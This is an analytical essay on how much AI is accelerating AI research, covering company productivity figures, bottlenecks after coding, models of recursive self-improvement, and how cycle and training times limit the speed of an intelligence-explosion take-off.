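Most public evidence on AI's research ability comes from benchmarks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that these mainly cover software engineering rather than the choice of research ideas, and that an AI that scores well may not make a company much more productive once the company has to fit it into its existing work. They propose that companies also record how researchers spend their time, how much compute goes to each use, and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than people.

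Anthropic and OpenAI have since published some figures of this kind, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The figures below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and an estimate METR published in November, which thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
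| Output with AI compared to output without it, as Anthropic's research staff estimated in March 2026 | 4 times |
| Speed-up that Claude achieved on code for training a small model, April 2026 | 52 times |
| AI working time at OpenAI for each day of human work, August 2026 | 3.1 days |
| Acceleration of AI research at Anthropic, as METR estimated in November 2026 | 1.9 times, perhaps up to 3 |

The figures differ so much because they measure different things. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The 52-fold speed-up is far larger than the threefold gain from a model a year earlier, or the fourfold gain that takes a skilled person four to eight hours on the same code. But its size depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

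OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days measures how long AI agents ran, not how much they achieved. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures, though many of its staff have the impression that the tools are meaningfully accelerating progress.

The fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 employees. Such self-reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment, METR researchers found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive, and METR has also shown that programmers can overestimate their gains. Those tools are long out of date, but people may still misjudge their own productivity. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

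Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that major AI milestones would probably arrive much sooner if the 4x figure were true. It also argues that careful staff surveys are currently among the best ways to measure the speed-up, especially for models outsiders can't use, so companies should explain exactly what their surveys measure.

METR's estimate of 1.9 comes closest to answering the question because it measures how much AI speeds up research as a whole rather than a single activity. The estimate is for an internal model that Anthropic had not released. thezvi thinks it is incompatible with Anthropic's confident judgement that its new Mythos 5.2 model stayed below the company's threshold for risks from automated research. In July, Anthropic had said that another model, Claude Opus 5, was not close to replacing the company's researchers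 and engineers.

The survey and METR's estimate may be compatible. If AI made cognitive labour four times as productive and compute stayed fixed, the formula with γ at 0.5 predicts that research would speed up by a factor of 1.6 at an elasticity of 0.5, 2 at an elasticity of 1, and 2.25 at an elasticity of 2. An overall speed-up of 1.9 falls within this range. Nobody can tell from today's speed-ups whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes, because the formula's predictions for the two cases are still too close together.

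To get more direct evidence, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both. They also ask companies to publish how much of their research spending goes to people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

### Work that piles up after the code

As coding gets faster, other steps cause more of the delay. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck, and that staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Its automated code reviewer might partly relieve the review bottleneck. A retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website.

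The pattern is clearer in the wider software industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If coding had been about 36% of the work, then by Amdahl's law a 2.8-fold speed-up in coding would raise releases by 30%, and even instant coding would raise them by only 56%. This is a rough illustration because the 180% is an upper figure.

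*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) found a similar problem in a survey of 637 American and British scientists. On average, they said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, which would make them about 1.2 times as productive in a 40-hour week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

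AI research resembles the scientists' problem more than the programmers'. An AI company can use every improvement to its models, whereas software developers may partly have run short of users, since downloads didn't rise to match the extra software. But AI researchers wait mainly for processors, while many scientists have to wait for cells to grow or for time on an instrument. AI can shorten the wait for processors by making experiments more efficient.

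OpenAI's experience in August suggests that experiments compete for processors. The company restricted work on a new class of models for security reasons, and within a week the reinforcement learning compute used for those models fell by 59%. Increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop, apparently because researchers had other experiments waiting. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record that month, but OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had grown too, so the record is weak evidence about research on fixed hardware.

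### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, accepts in his Interconnects newsletter post *Lossy self-improvement* that AI is already improving AI. He expects it to automate most engineering and much routine research, including choosing settings and running small experiments. He still predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, because each further increase in AI labour brings more repetition and friction.

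Much of Lambert's case concerns the kind of research that AI can automate. AI agents do well at improving one number, such as a model's loss, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and a change that helps with one often damages another. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially in making those gains without making the model worse elsewhere. The best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together. Lambert also recalls that automated network design caused excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed how he worked.

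He also doubts that companies can use huge numbers of agents well. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. A researcher can gain a lot from directing three or four agents, and some can direct 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Executives also have to divide scarce compute among competing projects, and better models don't remove disagreements about which projects to prioritize.

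Anthropic answers that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at such work. This fits the progress of AI software since 2018, but it doesn't fully answer Lambert, who describes how hard it is to combine incremental improvements.

The evidence on AI models' research judgement is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and had its models suggest a next step. Another model, given access to how the session ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The models are therefore increasingly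 useful when a researcher has gone wrong, but they rarely improve on a good decision.

In another Anthropic experiment, agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed and tested hypotheses, shared their findings, and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. This took 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Parallel agents can therefore be very productive on a single problem, but people had chosen this problem and its scoring. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which is the kind of loss Lambert describes.

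A limit on how many tasks a person can invent would matter less if AI agents could set tasks for one another. Lambert expects the agents to run into the same limit soon, and OpenAI's data so far give his view some support. Agents at OpenAI did more of every kind of research work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of their output.

Even so, losses alone don't imply that progress will be roughly linear. Every feedback loop has losses, but it can still accelerate if enough of the gain remains after each cycle. The frictions Lambert describes would lower b in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, but he doesn't estimate by how much. Without that estimate, his argument is a good reason to expect less acceleration than the number of agents would suggest, but not to expect none.

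### Early systems and full replacement

If an early AI system can't choose research directions well, people would still have to choose them. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. Suppose it is 5%, and AI does the rest instantly. Cognitive labour then becomes 20 times as productive, because researchers can spend all their time on the remaining twentieth. With γ at 0.5 and compute fixed, research would run 1.9 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5, 4.5 times as fast at 1, and 7.5 times as fast at 2.

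This is roughly the most a system without good research judgement could add under these assumptions. METR's estimate of 1.9 for the AI of late 2026 is already near the bottom of the range. So the claim that early AI would add little is too pessimistic, even if AI lacks the creativity to set its own direction. But doubling the pace would still mean a slow take-off, because ten years of research would take five.

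A system that replaces all researchers removes the limit of 20. The amount of cognitive labour then depends on how many copies the company can run, and better algorithms let the same processors run more of them. Whitfill and Wu show that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If the two are substitutes, research effort can keep growing, and an explosion is possible as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If they are complements, research effort approaches a ceiling. An explosion would then require each advance to make the next so much easier that human researchers alone could have set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

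A ceiling on the speed-up doesn't by itself rule out a fast take-off. A 32-fold ceiling would allow decades of research at today's pace to fit into a year, though a twofold ceiling would not. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one using software alone, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

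The elasticity also determines how much research would speed up if AI took over the last work that still needs humans. If the elasticity is 2, going from 20 times the labour to 100 times would raise the pace from 7.5 to 30, so the arrival of AI with good research judgement would cause a sudden jump. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same step would raise the pace only from 1.9 to 1.98, and the company would gain far more from adding chips than from replacing its last researchers.

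## How the length of each cycle shapes the growth of capability

A speed-up in research, whether twofold or thirtyfold, is only the first round of recursive self-improvement. The rest of the take-off depends on whether the gains grow or shrink from one round to the next, and on the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to its improved successor.

### The growth equation

Most models of this feedback start from

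dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of AI, k sets the pace at the start, and r measures how strongly progress depends on the capability already reached. It is the same equation as the one for the "curve of capability". Its meaning is easiest to see in doublings, because each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a year:

| r | Time for each doubling, in months | Result |
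|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, … | A grows with the square of time |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, … | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, … | A becomes infinite after 41 months |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … | A becomes infinite after 24 months |

In Yudkowsky's upload example, r = 2 and A is the speed of the uploads' computers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) isn't sure that anyone who uses such equations expects A to become infinite. People use them because a curve that goes to infinity may fit much of A's growth better than an exponential does, before some limit stops that growth.

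### Where r comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research improves technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work among researchers. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by only about 1.5. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how much harder improvements become to find as technology advances. With a fixed number of researchers, technology's percentage growth rate falls steadily.

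Once AI does the research, L depends on A. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the compute that runs the AI researchers. Doubling either doubles the number of researchers, so L = CA, and

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Doubling the software's efficiency yields 2^λ times as much research, but the next doubling requires 2^β times as much, so growth accelerates when λ exceeds β.

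Because A measures only efficiency here, the equation describes a growing number of researchers whose intelligence stays the same. Ord calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects estimates of a closely related quantity, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. They also call this r, but it is not the exponent in the growth equation, so it is called ρ here. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, Jones's equation settles into a state in which efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers, so ρ equals λ/β. Both r and ρ pass 1 when λ equals β, but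 they can differ a lot in size.

Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, which compared gains in the efficiency of algorithms with the growth of the research behind them:

| Field | ρ |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2022 | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solving systems of logical conditions | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
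| Algorithms in general, a rougher estimate by Eth and Davidson | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition. Epoch AI measured research in that field by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, without accounting for their skill or how much compute they had. It also measured the cost of training a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a trained system.

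Davidson and Houlden adjust the estimate further so that it applies to a take-off. They start from 1.4 and double it, because a company can use more efficient training to build a more capable model as well as a cheaper one. They raise the figure to about 4 to include gains from post-training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware makes available. A final reduction, for returns that worsen by 2030, leaves a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%, where Eth and Davidson had put it between 30% and 60%.

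These adjustments are large compared with the difference between 1.2 and 1. The two upward adjustments nearly triple the estimate, which would otherwise be about 0.4. The larger one relies on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity. The reduction from 3 to 1.7 comes from replacing Epoch AI's figure for image recognition, a doubling every 9 months, with OpenAI's figure of 16 months. The data are therefore insufficient to determine whether software progress would accelerate by itself.

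A value of 1.2 also implies only slight acceleration. Davidson and Houlden's central values are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, and they halve λ because thinking is only one of the two inputs to research. The exponent in the growth equation is then 1 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 1.05. Each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, so the pace doubles only after 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement. Most of the speed in their central case comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research, which they expect to make software progress about eight times as fast.

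Progress can still be fast when ρ is below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, the first doubling takes a month and ρ is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the one before, but software improves about 30-fold in the first year.

### Diminishing returns in chess

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the feedback might be far weaker. He made the case on the blog of CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, in a post last updated in January 2018. The ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while both computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially. Suppose designing machines is like playing chess, so that each doubling of a machine's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to its performance as a designer. Then

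dA/dt = k log A

and after time T, intelligence has grown roughly in proportion to T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten, who had studied the theory of how much computers gain from extra resources, found this very plausible. He concluded that people who expect an explosion have to explain why machine design would be different.

The demand is fair, but chess ratings are poor evidence for the answer. They are logarithmic, as Tyler said in the forum debates and Ord repeats, so progress that looks like a straight line in ratings can also count as exponential. The ratings don't show which scale would matter for a machine that designs machines.

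The table's estimate for computer chess is closer to Felten's question, because it concerns the work of designing chess programs rather than the games they play. Each doubling of research produced 0.8 doublings in the efficiency of the programs' algorithms. If λ is 1, this gives an exponent of 0.75, and capability grows with the fourth power of time. So in chess, at least, a self-improving designer's capability would grow more slowly than an exponential, as Felten suspected, but much faster than T log T.

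### Growth in separate cycles

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, an AI system has to find an improvement, build it into a successor and put the successor to work. Ord compares this with the feedback howl between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel between them. A model can ignore steps that short, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

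Let A_n be the capability after n cycles. If each cycle adds an amount that depends on the capability so far, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

When every cycle takes the same time, capability stays finite at every date, however steeply f rises, because only finitely many cycles fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. With f(A) = A², for example, the continuous equation reaches infinity in a finite time, but the version in steps gives doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

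Capability can become infinite only if the cycles themselves get shorter. Let T_n be the generation time of the nth cycle and ΔA_n the capability gained in it. Ord's theorem is that A becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if

- the sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite, and
- the sum ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … is infinite.

If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability never rises by more than that total, even after infinitely many cycles. If the times have a finite total but the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many cycles finish before a certain date, and capability passes every level by then.

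Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for narrowly missing the other. Cycle times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite, so capability stays finite at any given time even if every cycle multiplies it by an enormous factor. If the nth cycle instead takes 1/n^1.01, the sum is finite, and capability becomes infinite in a finite time even if the nth cycle adds only 1/n. On a graph of capability against time, the curve can become vertical only if cycle times shrink to zero, because each cycle adds a finite amount.

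Strong feedback with a minimum cycle time therefore normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Felten was wrong to infer that growth can be at most exponential if it cannot be infinite.

### Solomonoff and Moravec

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which the cycle does shrink to zero. In his 1985 model, as Ord retells it, AI does the work that keeps Moore's Law going. Each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before, as with Yudkowsky's uploads: two years, one year, half a year and so on, which add up to four years.

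Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later found that the total time can stay finite even with a much weaker speed-up. If the researchers of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, 2/4, 2/9 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the total has no limit, although it grows so slowly that about 12,000 generations would fit into twenty years. The dividing line between finite and unlimited totals is slightly above n, at n × log n × log(log n) and so on, and any reliably larger speed-up gives a finite total.

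Both models leave out manufacturing time. Suppose manufacturing takes up one year of Solomonoff's initial two-year cycle and cannot be shortened. The first four generations then take 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 years, and no later generation takes less than one year. After four years, when Solomonoff's computers would be infinitely fast, these have doubled in speed only twice. The fixed delay limits the long-run rate to one doubling a year, twice the initial rate, instead of letting it grow without limit.

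### How long each loop takes

Ord expects every feedback loop in AI development to reach a minimum cycle length of this kind. His examples range from seconds, for an AI agent that rewrites the instructions and tools around its own model, to decades, for a successor to EUV lithography. The factory figures in this table come from TSMC, and the figure of three and a half years matches OpenAI's Jalapeño.

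| Loop | Length of a cycle | What keeps it from shrinking to zero |
|---|---|---|
| AI software, same model | Seconds or more | Each change needs a test, and gains soon run out unless the model changes too |
| AI software, new model | About 3 months to train, plus research and testing | Experiments and training need computation, part of it in sequence |
| Chip technology, existing process | About 3.5 years | Wafers have to pass through the factory, often twice, before production grows |
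| Chip technology, new process | 5 to 7 years | Engineers need many rounds of test wafers, and often new machines |
| Chip production | 3 to 5 years to build a factory and bring it to full output | Construction, the supply of machines and electric power |

The length of a cycle is different from the time between improvements. Developing several processes at once, as TSMC does, brings improvements more often without making any of them feed back sooner.

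The quickest loop, in which an agent repeatedly redesigns its own tools, is also the weakest. It can complete thousands of cycles in a day, but Ord thinks it is very unlikely to go far while the agent's underlying model stays the same. Large-scale software improvement has mostly required new training.

### Training time

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson asks how much the three months of training would slow a software-driven take-off. Training time isn't fixed, because a company can give up some capability to shorten it. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given model, the company can train a better model in three months or an equally good one in six weeks.

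Davidson roughly estimated that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Training must also become twice as fast, or it will take up more and more of each cycle, and speeding it up requires a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios the most. If one doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number to two. The central values that Davidson and Houlden published later imply 20 doublings, so retraining would add only 5%. When they included retraining in their simulations, the chance of compressing three years of progress into one hardly changed.

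The delay is longer if AI takes over research suddenly, before anybody has shortened the training runs. Davidson simulated this case with software that initially improves about ten times as fast as in 2025:

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | Months to infinity without retraining | With a first training run of 100 days | With a first training run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
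| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

He concludes that a take-off of less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs are already much shorter when it starts, or AI can improve a lot without new training from scratch. The second exception is important because much recent progress has come from post-training. A cycle that repeats only the post-training could be shorter than three months, though that stage has grown.

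The infinities in the table come from a continuous model, in which training never stops and every gain feeds back at once. Ord's theorem gives the condition under which separate training runs could also reach infinite capability, and Eth and Davidson give an example that satisfies it. If the first run takes two months and each later one is 25% shorter, infinitely many runs fit into eight months. But after eight runs, about seven months in, the next would have to take six days, and soon afterwards a run would have to finish in hours. At some point the runs would stop getting shorter, and from then on capability could grow only as fast as the improvement from each run allowed.

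### Three trajectories

Three hypothetical cases over three years illustrate the effect of a minimum cycle time. In all three, every cycle doubles capability. In the first case, each cycle takes six months. In the second, the first cycle takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month, so the cycles last 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1 months and so on. In the third, much better AI needs new hardware, which keeps each cycle at two years.

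| Time since the start | Always six months | Halving down to one month | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times | 16 times | 1 |
| 2 years | 16 times | 65,536 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 64 times | 268 million times | 2 times |
| Time to improve a thousandfold | 5 years | 17.5 months | 20 years |

If the cycle kept halving without the floor, capability would become infinite at the end of the first year. The floor limits growth to 16-fold by then, but the take-off is still very fast.

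These figures hold only if a short cycle improves capability as much as a long one. If each cycle added only 25%, three years would bring a 3.8-fold improvement with the six-month cycle and about a 500-fold improvement with the shrinking cycle. Limits on software efficiency could also cap the growth. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient after AI takes over the research. If capability rises in step with efficiency, the shrinking cycle would reach the lower limit after about 28 months.

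The two-year cycle looks very slow mainly because it brings only one doubling. A new generation of hardware may bring more. If each cycle brought a tenfold gain, capability would be ten times its starting level after three years, since only one cycle would be complete. The six-month cycle would double capability six times in those three years, so the single hardware cycle would need a 64-fold gain to match it.

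### Delay and the strength of the feedback

A long cycle slows the feedback without switching it off, as Burtsev shows in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). He describes the feedback by a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much more productive research becomes when AI becomes more capable, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and integration, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1, but the gains shrink toward zero if R is below 1.

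The delay τ between an improvement and its effect on later research limits how fast a lead can grow, though it does not appear in R. Even with unlimited research effort, a small lead can grow at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ, or by a factor of R per delay. If R is 1.5, a six-month delay lets the lead grow at most 2.25-fold a year. A two-year delay limits growth to 22% a year, which outsiders could easily mistake for ordinary progress.

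Burtsev's four reference scenarios also show that AI can go from human level to superintelligence quickly despite a delay in the feedback. All four assume a delay of half a year and differ only in the strength of the feedback. The transition takes 53 years with the weakest feedback and 0.45 years with the strongest. The fastest transition is shorter than one delay because the gains already in the pipeline are large enough to complete it. Burtsev had no data to estimate the feedback strengths and chose them to illustrate the mechanism, so the years mean little. But the same is true of chips in general, since a large enough gain can complete the transition without compounding, even if a slow cycle limits how often gains compound.

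### The phases of a take-off

Ord expects the generation time to reach its minimum before intelligence reaches any ceiling. If each cycle improves AI by about the same percentage, growth then goes through four phases:

0. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more of the work and the cycle gets shorter, so the growth rate itself rises. Growth is faster than exponential.
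2. The cycle reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at the pace of machines.
3. Capability approaches a limit and levels off.

An early AI system operates during the transition from phase 0 to phase 1, when people still do part of every cycle. If taking over all of the human work would make the cycle twelve times faster, as a forum commenter imagined in 2012, taking over half of it would not quite double the pace, and more than half of the gain would come from taking over the last tenth.

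A fast take-off would therefore also begin with slow improvement, so we can infer little from a slow start about the speed of phase 2. That speed depends on the minimum cycle time and the gain per cycle. If factory time takes up most of the cycle, phase 1 will be brief and phase 2 will not be much faster than phase 0. If human work on software takes up most of it, the early system's modest contribution is the start of a much larger speed-up.

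Early growth rates can also mislead in the opposite direction. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, many models would predict that it would reach infinity in a finite time. Ord points out that if the same pattern continued forever, it never would. No set of measurements can settle which will happen, because the theorem depends on what happens to all later cycles. He suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning. If a company cut its cycle from six months to three, its growth rate would double even if each new model improved on the last by the same amount as before.
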